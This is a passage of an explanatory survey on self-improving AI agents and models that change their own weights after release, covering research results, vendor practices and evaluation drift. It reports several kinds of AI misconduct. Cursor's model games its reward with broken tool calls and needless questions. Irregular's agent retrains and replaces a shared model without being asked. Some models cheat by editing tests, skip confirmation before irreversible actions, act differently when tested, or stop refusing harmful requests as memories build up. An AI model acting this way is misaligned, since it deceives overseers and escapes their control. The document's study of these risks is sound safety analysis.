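Several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine changed how the system searches for improvements. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a version by how well its descendants perform, because a high-scoring agent does not necessarily produce good descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the inventors of the Huxley-Gödel Machine proved that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of this quantity would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. In earlier systems, an agent typically revised itself after looking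 at a single attempt at a single task, usually a failure. The method in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead bases each edit on a comparison of related versions under controlled conditions, to isolate which inherited changes made a difference.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives results for two later systems on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, and a system by Liu and colleagues reached 78.3% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. These figures are weak evidence about which search method is best, because the systems used different models.

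In the Huxley and Mendel machines, people redesigned the generator and the agents worked within it. *Hyperagents* let the system do some of that redesign itself, and in preliminary tests Zhang and colleagues also let it alter the rule for choosing parents. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, they found gains only comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The advantage was clearer in other fields, such as reviewing papers, where skill at the task does not help an agent rewrite its own code. An editable generator may therefore add little in coding, the field where researchers have studied self-editing most.

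### One cycle of MOSS

The research systems improved themselves against benchmarks. A deployed assistant has no benchmark for its owner's daily work, its code is much larger, and its user's data must survive every change. Cai and colleagues designed MOSS for these conditions in May 2026. One cycle on OpenClaw goes as follows:

1. A scheduled job reads recent conversations, and a model picks out passages where the agent did badly. Users can also flag a conversation themselves. MOSS closes a batch at eight passages by default, and a command starts the repair.
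2. MOSS calls an outside coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. In separate calls, the coding agent locates the fault, plans a repair, reviews the plan, writes the code and reviews the code.
3. MOSS builds a new version of OpenClaw and has it repeat the failed tasks several times. It does this in temporary containers, which are isolated software environments, without access to the live system or the user's data.
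4. A model grades four to seven points per task as strong, adequate, weak or missing. MOSS fixes these points before the first repair, using the original conversations as the baseline. It then accepts the new version, tries again, or concludes that the model or the harness's design stands in the way.
5. If the user agrees, MOSS restarts OpenClaw from the new version and keeps the user's conversations, memory and login details. It checks the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. Unless three checks in a row succeed, it restores the last working version.

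The user can read the plans, code changes and grades before agreeing, but the safeguards have gaps. If several rounds bring no improvement, MOSS accepts the best version it has, so an offer to update does not always mean the repair worked. The user normally agrees in conversation and the agent then issues the command, so approval depends on the agent relaying the answer faithfully. The checks after the restart confirm that the program is running but do not test the quality of its answers.

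MOSS is a fixed generator. The coding agent edits OpenClaw's code, while MOSS controls the order of the steps, the verdict and the swap. But part of MOSS runs in the same container as OpenClaw, so keeping the two separate depends on strict limits on what the coding agent may edit.

### Whether source edits can fix what text edits cannot

Cai and colleagues argue that text edits cannot fix some faults. The harness's code determines where a message goes and the order in which certain steps run. If it sends a message to the wrong place, a new note or skill will not help, because the model does not control where the message goes. Code can also do anything a text edit can, and a code change applies every time, whereas a model may overlook an instruction, especially as instructions pile up over weeks of use.

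This is convincing for faults that lie in the code, but it is less clear how common those faults are. Cai and colleagues hold that code faults make up a larger share as harnesses become more complex, but they do not count them. They also describe MOSS as the only system of its kind that changes the harness, although their reference list includes a companion project to Hermes Agent that changes prompts and code.

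The experiment used four tasks from a benchmark, with DeepSeek V3.2 as OpenClaw's model. There were two pairs of tasks, each with a Chinese and an English version. In one pair, the agent had to check whether urgent support tickets had met their deadlines. In the other, it had to trace why restocking jobs were failing. The agent tended to give incomplete answers, which MOSS traced to how the harness handled tool results. The agent often bundled several lookups into one command, and the results came back merged, with some no longer matched to the right item. The repair added 177 lines of code across three files. It blocks these bundled commands, and it detects results that cover several items and inserts a hint for the model.

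After one round, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the English restocking task finished above the pass mark of 0.75, rising from 0.21 to 0.90. The Chinese version of the same task reached 0.46.

The result only partly supports the argument for source edits. The block works every time, but the hint is still text that the model has to read and follow. Cai and colleagues did not try to fix the same failures with a new skill or prompt, so the experiment does not show that changing the code was necessary. The final scores come from the same four tasks that MOSS used to find and check the repair, so the change's effect on other tasks is untested. The experiment also did not test human approval, because the system gave the user's consent automatically for this run.

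## Systems that change their own weights after release

MOSS can rewrite OpenClaw's program, but it doesn't change the language model inside. Some systems also update the model's weights. People can't read a weight update the way they can read a saved note or a code edit, and it can affect the model's answers on any subject. Updating weights also takes less equipment than one might expect.

### From a correction to a new checkpoint

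Suppose the invoice assistant charges a hotel bill to office supplies, and the clerk changes the account to travel. A nightly weight update could use this correction as follows:

1. The assistant stores the invoice with the clerk's answer. By evening it has perhaps 200 such pairs.
2. The training script runs each invoice through the model again and calculates a loss, which is a measure of error. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the model gave "travel" a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61. At 90% it would be only 0.11.
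3. The script calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight. It then takes a gradient step: new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a gradient of 2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4998. The script repeats this many times over the day's examples.
4. The script saves the new weights in a file, called a checkpoint.
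5. The server switches to the new checkpoint, ideally after an acceptance test, and the next morning's invoices go to the new version.

The script changed a great many weights to make the assistant more likely to count hotels as travel, but nothing in the new file corresponds to a rule about hotels. The same changes may also affect how the assistant treats restaurant bills or conference fees.

The feedback often doesn't include the right answer. A programmer who rejects a suggested line of code seldom explains what would have been better. In such cases, the script can use reinforcement learning, which turns the person's reaction into a reward and makes outputs that received high rewards more likely.

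The reward values affect how often the assistant shows suggestions. Suppose the reward is 0.7 for an accepted suggestion, −0.3 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3. Training will therefore favour showing suggestions that have more than a 30% chance of acceptance. A larger penalty for rejection would raise that threshold, so the assistant would show fewer suggestions.

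Reinforcement learning generally works best with "on-policy" data, meaning outputs from the same version of the model that is being trained. Feedback on an older version is less useful for improving the current one, which gives vendors a technical reason to release new versions quickly.

### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary training needs much more memory than running the model does. It has to keep a gradient for every weight, and the usual algorithms also keep two running averages for each one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, which is far more than an ordinary graphics card holds.

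Low-rank adaptation, usually shortened to LoRA, avoids most of this. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W frozen and trains a small addition to it, in the form of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 65,536 entries, about 0.4% as many as W. Their product is a full-sized matrix, but it can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions. A higher rank allows more varied changes but requires training and storing more entries.

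The script needs gradients and running averages only for the added matrices, which engineers call the adapter. The frozen weights of the 7-billion-weight model take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 3.5 if the vendor compresses them to four bits. Training can therefore fit on one good graphics card. If the model has 32 layers and the script adapts four matrices of this size in each, the adapter has 8.4 million entries and takes up about 17 megabytes. A customer who saved a new adapter every night for a year would need about 6 gigabytes of storage.

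Because adapters are small files, a vendor can now put a training tool inside a product. A vendor with 200 customers can ship all of them the same large base model, with a script that builds a different adapter at each site. Despite its small size, an adapter can have a large effect because it is used to calculate every answer.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A model may get worse at old tasks when it trains on new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the decline is severe. It happens because the model uses the same weights for many tasks, and each gradient step adjusts them using only the current training examples.

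Suppose the invoice assistant works for a building firm that receives foreign invoices only in autumn, so the script trains on domestic invoices all spring and summer. The loss doesn't penalize changes that damage currency conversion, so that skill may fade. The assistant's accuracy on each day's invoices could rise throughout, and nobody would notice the damage until the foreign invoices arrived.

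The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, in which the script mixes old examples with the new ones. Another remedy penalizes changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Adapters leave the original weights unchanged, so the owner can restore the original model by removing the adapter, but the combined model can still forget while the adapter is in place.

Replay, which mixes old training data with new, is easier for the vendor than for the customer because the vendor usually has the original data. The customer receives only the model and may have to delete its own old records for privacy reasons. In Feuerriegel's study of Bosch data, the methods that cut maintenance costs all preserved earlier learning, so a training script that ignores forgetting may not produce similar savings. Safety training can fade too, since a loss calculated only on invoices, for example, does not reward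 the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests.

### Cursor's models learn from programmers

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, is among the clearest public examples of a vendor that retrains on live feedback. Its Tab model suggests the next edit to the programmer, who can accept or ignore it. Cursor reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. A Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

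By these figures, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions. If the old acceptance rate had been 30%, for example, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model showed.

Cursor's Composer is an agent that carries out whole programming tasks, so feedback on it is harder to interpret. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from real use and converts users' reactions into rewards. The company trains a new checkpoint, tests it for serious regressions using a set of tests that includes its own CursorBench, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several improved versions in a day. If an outside assessor spent a week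 testing one version, Cursor could release more than thirty newer ones in that time.

The measured effects on Composer 1.5 were modest. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and its response delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor took these measurements of its own product, and the first two are indirect signs of quality, because a programmer may keep an edit without noticing a bug in it. With this many users, small improvements could still add up over repeated cycles.

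The live model also learned to get better rewards without doing better work. It produced broken tool calls, which let it avoid negative rewards, and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. A user could easily miss the second behaviour, because an assistant that asks before editing may look careful. Cursor can compare behaviour across all its users and change the reward. If the training ran separately inside each customer's copy, there might be nobody able to spot the pattern.

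Scale also helps with training. Cursor found the reward signal noisy even with fresh data and needed large batches to make progress. A single office might take months to produce as much feedback, so Cursor's method is a poor fit for a packaged generator. On-site learning is more practical where each example carries more information, such as when a clerk supplies the right account.

GitHub works more slowly than Cursor on a similar product, the next-edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant. It trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests each new one offline, with its own staff and in a live comparison on users. This gives GitHub more time than Cursor to find faults that a standard test misses, but its data is less fresh.

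Other companies can copy the faster approach. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to open-source training software, describes a loop in which each accepted or rejected code completion becomes a reward. The software updates the model and sends it straight back to the live agent to collect more reactions. After this training, a live comparison determines whether the new model goes into general use, so the people who supply the feedback use versions that have not yet passed it.

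None of these products contains a packaged generator, because the vendor keeps the generator, but a Cursor user's model may still change between morning and afternoon.

### MVTec brings retraining to the factory

Machine-vision systems that inspect goods on production lines often fail when the goods or the lighting change. MVTec's June 2026 learning feature lets its deep-learning models adapt to such changes. Automation World lists the announcement under topics that include training on ordinary processors, retraining with limited data and preventing catastrophic forgetting. All of these matter to a factory that wants to retrain a model itself.

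If a bottling plant switches from blue caps to green ones, an inspection model trained only on blue caps may start rejecting good bottles. An engineer can photograph some green caps, mark which are sound, and retrain the model on a computer in the plant. The engineer can then check it on saved pictures of both colours before putting it back on the line. The plant doesn't have to wait for the vendor and can keep its pictures on site.

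This kind of training tool is a fixed part of the product that produces a new model when the customer decides to run it. The task is narrow, and a plant that keeps its old pictures can use them to test directly whether the new model has forgotten what the old one learned. But the vendor may never see the new model, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

### How far SIA retrains itself

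In the Cursor and MVTec cases, people decide how to train. *SIA*, a May 2026 paper from the company Hexo Labs, describes a system that leaves more of that decision to an AI. A task-specific agent attempts the work, and a Feedback-Agent reads a full record of each attempt. It then chooses whether to rewrite the harness or train the weights. If it chooses training, it also picks the algorithm.

The task-specific agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a rank-32 adapter. The Feedback-Agent changed the harness first and switched to updating the weights when progress stalled. On LawBench, a test of choosing the correct criminal charge from 191 in Chinese law, harness changes raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and weight updates then raised it to 70.1%. The earlier best was 45.0%. SIA also produced a program for a calculation used in predicting protein structure that ran in 1,017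 microseconds, compared with an earlier best of 1,161. In removing noise from genetic data, it scored 0.289, compared with 0.240 for an earlier method.

The 70.1% score on LawBench may overstate how well the agent would do on new cases, because the training reward came from the same 913 cases used for the final score. The agent answered the legal questions by writing programs to classify the cases, and SIA ran these programs on the test cases during training. *SIA* attributes the gain to "domain intuition" that no prompt or harness could provide, but the model may have learned to write programs that suit this particular test. *SIA-W*, a later version of the work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that weight updates raised the LawBench score by 16 percentage points rather than 20.1.

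The name, short for "Self Improving AI", also needs qualifying. The loop changed the harness and weights of the task-specific agent (A in the earlier notation), but it never changed the Feedback-Agent that directed the training (G). The Feedback-Agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a separate model from Anthropic. The training also ran on rented data-centre chips, although a company could in principle run a similar loop on its own machines.

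### Models that edit their own weights directly

Two papers from November 2026 come closer to literal self-modification because the model itself chooses the changes to its weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, an open model with 27 billion weights edits them without calculating gradients and gains 6.6 points.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that carries out household tasks in a test environment. The agent, also a 27-billion-weight model, often reasoned until it hit its reply length limit without choosing an action, which wasted the step. Working on itself over four nights, it found this fault and changed one block of its weights. The researchers compared the edited agent with the original on tasks it had not practised, using the same starting conditions for both. Over 48 attempts, the edited agent wasted 145 fewer steps, about three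 per attempt, and produced 57,000 fewer tokens.

The larger agent measured its edits before settling on one, and the improvement lasted through the later nights. A smaller agent, with 9 billion weights, edited itself without asking for a test, and its change failed when the researchers checked it. This is some evidence that a capable model can make a useful and lasting repair to itself. But the fault was narrow, and it is easier to measure whether a household robot wastes fewer steps than whether an assistant gives better advice.

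These models are partly editable generators in a strong sense, because a bad edit could damage the agent's ability to recognise bad edits. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* describes the agent as its own examiner, but the 9-billion-weight model's failed edit shows the value of a check that the agent does not run.

### Irregular's agent retrains its own model unasked

The researchers in those studies set out to build systems that change themselves. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, examined whether an agent would retrain its own model during ordinary maintenance. Irregular built a system with two copies of one open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download), both loaded from the same checkpoint. One copy powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain.

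The application was meant to translate plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. One request, for example, was for a new column of ratings, each reduced by 1.09. The model could not have learned kelp in its original training, and the application initially scored 0% on a set of held-out queries, so any later success had to come from something the agent did.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code and local tests, as well as the model's weights and the tools to train and deploy a new model.

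The agent concluded that the shared model was causing the problem. Although nobody had asked it to retrain the model, it did so and replaced the old checkpoint with the new one. This changed the application, as the task required, but also changed the model that would power future copies of the coding agent.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when neither the task nor the files suggested training. They were less reliable at completing the whole update, so their proposals did not always lead to a working replacement.

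Irregular also demonstrated that such training could lead the new model to absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the original source. Deleting or restricting the source file would therefore not have removed the secret from the system. In another demonstration, the training removed a refusal the model had previously learned. Both changes reached every service and coding agent that used the shared model, including those with no connection to the original fault.

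The design supports the main finding well. The invented language and the 0% baseline rule out existing knowledge as an explanation, and the task's neutral wording rules out an instruction to retrain. By changing the surroundings, Irregular could also show which conditions encouraged or discouraged retraining.

However, the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary deployments. Irregular gave the agent everything it needed to replace its own model. Many companies use closed models over the internet, so their coding agents cannot reach the weights. Companies that host their own models can keep agents away from the weights and the deployment path. The task also made retraining a reasonable choice, because the model did not know kelp. Many ordinary software faults have a clear fix in the code, and in the experiment retraining was less likely when such a fix existed. The demonstrations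 with secrets and refusals show what can happen when an agent chooses the training data, but not that a typical repair would have these effects.

The agent also doesn't have to want to change itself for this to happen. An engineer with the same task and tools might well have retrained the model too, but would probably have known that other services used it and might have asked before replacing it. Irregular similarly points out that training a model and deploying one may each be a legitimate part of the job, but together they can produce a lasting change that nobody approved. It recommends controlling both whether an agent may modify the model and how the modified model is evaluated and approved.

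The case also shows how a packaged generator can arise by accident. Irregular's training tools were ordinary software with no self-modifying features. They became part of a loop because the agent using them ran on the model they could change. A company could create the same loop just by choosing one good open model for several jobs and giving its coding agent broad access.

### Frontier laboratories at the end of 2026

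As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google continuously updates the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable available) using data from its deployment. The companies release new versions at intervals, and the weights normally stay fixed between releases. An agent built on such a model may still learn by changing its notes, skills or code, as OpenClaw does.

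Recent descriptions of the field are consistent with this. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* calls current models "trained once and frozen". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes almost the same phrase from Noeri, a startup that wants to build models that keep learning after deployment. These statements are only moderate evidence, because Noeri has a commercial reason to stress how current models differ from the ones it wants to build, and outsiders cannot check what happens inside a laboratory. A company could also make small updates to a model without changing its name.

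AI laboratories learn from their users in batches. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. If the model had been updating itself every few hours, OpenAI would have had a harder time identifying which change caused the flattery.

Updating a model's weights after release carries other practical risks. A frontier model serves millions of people, so an update that helps programmers might make the model worse at medical questions. A model that learns from one customer's documents could reveal them to another, and people could deliberately feed it bad examples. Separate adapters for each customer would reduce these risks, but the company would then have to test many models instead of one.

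The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. The deployed systems may still use frozen frontier models, because the survey includes agents that change only their tools or other parts of the harness. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but does not find that existing studies establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

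For now, frequent learning from use is easier to find in specialised products such as Cursor's, though even there it supplements ordinary training. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026 as a named new version and credits the improvement to more training, more complex practice tasks and new learning methods. It built both Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Open models of this quality let a product company control and retrain the weights without building its own frontier model.

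## How small changes add up, and why they are hard to undo

A system that updates itself every night can end up far from the version that passed its tests, even if each update is small. The people responsible for it may not notice the change, and when they do, they may find it hard to reverse.

### How an evaluation goes out of date

An evaluation describes only the version that the evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with CodeBot in their normal work, so it gets better at exploiting them, and the original finding that its ability was limited no longer holds. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling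 the truth. If updates reward whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns that people who object are usually honest, and it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more cautiously with testers than with everyone else.

These are thought experiments, and the Initiative expects frontier models to be some way from learning like this. The most convincing case is the one in which refusals weaken, because it requires only a reward for pleasing users. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 came partly from such a reward. The risk that CodeBot learns to recognise tests depends on how people run them. The Initiative warns that repeated testing could teach a learning system to pass, but testers can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off.

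The Initiative proposes that evaluators state how long their results remain valid, and that a system be evaluated again if it drifts too far from its tested state. The second proposal requires a way to measure drift. Adding up the changes in the weights would be a poor measure, because a small change can have a large effect on behaviour. Measuring behaviour directly means running many of the tests again. The Initiative hopes researchers will eventually be able to check, after every update, whether the mechanisms inside a model that produce refusals are still intact, but it acknowledges that the tools for this do not exist yet.

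### Evaluating where a system is heading

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every update, so they propose evaluating how its behaviour changes over time. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories to find out what the system can turn into. For the invoice assistant, they might run fifty copies through a simulated year, some with careful clerks and others with careless or dishonest ones. At intervals, the evaluators would pause learning and measure each copy's abilities and tendencies. They would then use these histories to train a monitor that forecasts how a copy in real use will change.

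The simulations need to cover more than the skill being trained, because training can have unexpected side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which developers rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" personality and it began to mention goblins more often.

The proposal could fail in two ways. The system might be chaotic, like the weather, so that two almost identical copies soon behave very differently and their behaviour can't be forecast far ahead. It might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which the simulations never reach. Fifty harmless simulated years wouldn't rule out a system that goes badly wrong after a rare sequence of inputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to design systems that are easier to forecast. For example, a system could stop learning once it reaches the limit of reliable prediction, or an automatic circuit-breaker could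 pause or reverse learning when the monitor can no longer track the system.

This is a research programme, and the closest existing example cited is a model that predicts behaviour within a single conversation. It also seems much more feasible for a fixed generator, because an editable one may have changed since the simulations were run.

### Five layers, and a formula for comparing them

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam divides an agent into five layers: its original training, the later training that shapes its safety behaviour, its self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights after release. They differ in how fast they change and how easily people can inspect them. Tallam combines these differences in a score for how hard a layer is to govern:

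g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects the rest of the system, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe one. All four run from 0 to 1. The constant ε, set at 0.05, prevents division by zero.

For memory, Tallam uses μ = 0.70, c = 0.80, r = 0.35 and o = 0.55, which gives a score of 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60, or about 0.61. Changes to the weights score 0.90, even though they are less frequent, because people can hardly observe or reverse them. The self-description changes most often but scores only 0.02, because anyone can read it and restore an earlier version.

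Tallam chose these values for illustration and did not measure them, so the scores are not evidence that memory is thirty times harder to govern than a self-description. The formula is more useful for seeing what a safeguard might achieve. If the owner kept good backups and raised the reversibility of memory from 0.35 to 0.90, memory's score would fall from 0.61 to 0.09, even if the agent wrote notes just as often.

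The layers also affect each other. A new self-description changes what the agent pays attention to, which changes what it stores, and the stored notes may later become training data. Tallam calls this a ratchet because the longer people wait to reverse a change, the more its effects spread to other layers. Reviews therefore need to keep pace with the deepest layer that is changing, even if another layer is easier to read.

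### Restoring the self-description but not the memory

Tallam tested the ratchet on an agent that ran on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original self-description had instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty, and an edited version had instructions to be concise and decisive. While the agent was using the edited version, users repeatedly asked for fast answers with few caveats, and the agent selected what to keep in its memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. The agent answered five difficult questions, such as whether to install an urgent security patch when information was incomplete. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

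| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memory | Decisive | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Careful | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the restoration. Someone who read only the restored self-description would have expected a careful agent.

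The experiment was small, with one model family, five questions and a model as judge. It also lacked an important comparison, an agent that heard the same requests for speed but always had the careful self-description. Such an agent might have scored 5.4 too, which would mean the edit had no lasting effect and the tested agent was only doing what its users had asked it to remember.

Tallam then ran a ten-task pilot on two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and measured differences between texts without a judge. After the restoration, the answers' distance in meaning from the baseline was still nearly 80% of what it had been with both the edit and the memory. However, the memory consisted of 50 general technical questions and answers that the agent had not written, and the edit alone moved the answers about as far. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate a lasting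 effect of memory from the general effect of giving a model different text.

If an agent's model is frozen, its owner can undo the effects of an edit by restoring the self-description and clearing the memory. The model then receives exactly the same input as before the edit, so its behaviour returns to the baseline apart from random variation. However, clearing the memory also erases everything useful that the agent had learned.

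### The misevolution study

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm in systems that change themselves to improve at their work. They call unintended harm from such changes "misevolution." They tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out its steps).

The clearest decline in safety came from memory of earlier work. A coding agent running on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and summarised what had worked. Shao and colleagues then gave it a standard set of 160 requests for malicious programs. Access to the summaries cut its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests it carried out from 0.6% to 20.6%.

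In another test, a simulated customer-service agent stored its past cases and their customer ratings. Its behaviour stayed steady for 50 rounds, then deteriorated sharply by round 60. In between, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds earn high ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions at each check, so the exact timing is uncertain, but the logs support their explanation.

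Changes to weights caused a more gradual decline. Shao and colleagues compared models before and after the models trained on tasks they had invented for themselves. Every model became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. A monthly check might catch this steady decline in time but could easily miss a memory that goes wrong in a day.

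The workflow result shows that a harmless-looking improvement can make an agent less safe. An automatic method rearranged an agent's steps to raise its score on programming problems. The resulting agent produced three answers and combined them into one, and its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request was often the most harmful. Lin and colleagues call this kind of effect selective amplification, because the evaluation rewards ability and ignores safety.

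The tool tests measured risk, not whether safety declined over time. Agents wrote a tool for an innocent task and then faced a similar but more sensitive task. They acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, on average across eight models. When six models were offered outside software with hidden malicious code, the best refused only 7.28% of it.

Simple remedies helped, but not enough. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A warning to check outside software raised the best model's refusals from 7.28% to 69.0%. Extra safety training for one self-trained model raised its safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

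### Later tests of memory and skills

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeats the memory test on 11 newer models, with 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In customer service, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro went from 0% unsafe responses without the memories to 100% with them, and eight other models reached at least 90%. The remaining model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any field. The sales results are harder to interpret because the other ten models already gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of cases without the memories. Still, the customer-service result is too large and consistent to be explained by one weak model.

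Simply counting failures over time can mislead researchers. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent with memory on an employee's mailbox from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's privacy and other violations rose over time, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. The researchers therefore saved the memory at several points, asked the agent the same questions with each saved copy, and compared its answers with those of the same model without memory.

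Violations caused by memory rose as ordinary memories built up, even with no attacker involved. In one illustration, a medical office's assistant uses one diabetic patient's records to answer another's question. Shuffling the memories made little difference, so their content mattered more than the order in which the agent had stored them. A monitor that examined the retrieved memories before the model answered caught at least 97% of violations in tests.

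Owners may struggle to find bad memories by reading them, even though agents such as OpenClaw keep their notes in plain text. In experiments reported in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a user told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor coding chore, and the agent wrote itself a note. Later, in simulated high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an irreversible action without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58%. Without the notes, both did so in less than 1%.

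A language model acting as judge rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the user's instruction. But a note's breadth did not reliably predict how much harm it would cause, so an owner who deleted only the broadest notes could leave dangerous ones behind. Saving the original conversation was usually safer than saving the agent's note about it, though not in every kind of task.

Liang and colleagues also had agents repair outdated software tests, where changing the test was appropriate. After ten such sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of impossible programming tasks, up from 29%, mostly by altering the tests. Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed, from 18% to 19%. The study covers mostly one company's models in simulated tasks, but it shows that a stronger model does not always handle its memories better.

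Skills that agents save can also carry harm into later sessions. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, including OpenClaw and Hermes. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 went on to cause harm during innocent tasks in a new session. Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, so these figures would probably be lower for ordinary work. With OpenClaw, checking skills both when the agent saved them and when it reused them cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. Fixed warnings are a weaker defence, and in *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) they did not adequately protect agents whose memories contained misleading material.

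### Update opacity

Even an update that improves a system can cause mistakes if its users still expect the old behaviour. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) describes a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its answer. After an update, the doctor enters the same details for a similar patient and gets a different diagnosis. The doctor cannot tell whether the new answer corrects an old mistake or introduces a new one. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases like this, where even an expert cannot say why the current version answers the same input differently from an earlier version. A similar problem arises when a doctor moves between two hospitals whose copies of the system have learned from different patients.

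People learn through experience when to rely on a system. A clerk may find that the invoice assistant is always right about electricity bills and often wrong about travel, and so check only the travel invoices. An update can suddenly make this habit unsafe. Hatherley cites research in which the joint performance of people and AI fell sharply after an update and recovered as the users adjusted. If the system changes every night, users may never have time to adjust.

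One remedy is to limit how many previously correct answers an update may get wrong. A compatibility score measures this as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version handles 90 of 100 test invoices correctly and the new one handles 93. If the new version gets 84 of those 90 right, its score is 84/90, or about 0.93. It is more accurate overall, but it makes six new mistakes, perhaps on the kinds of invoices a clerk has stopped checking.

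Vendors can also describe each update to users, or provide a tool that explains why two versions differ. Hatherley doubts either would be enough. Descriptions of general changes rarely help with a particular decision, and writing them becomes impractical when updates come every other day. The tool's explanations are approximations and may make people overconfident.

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out that users may not learn about a change because nobody recorded it, because it is described in a technical document they cannot reach in time, or because they cannot understand the description. Announcing every change would make this worse by burying the important ones. They propose setting thresholds in advance, so that users hear about a change only when it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. This is sensible, but someone has to choose the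 thresholds, and a series of changes that each fall just below one could add up to a large change that nobody announces. Comparing each new version with the last one users were told about, and not just with the previous version, would catch that larger change.

### What rollback needs

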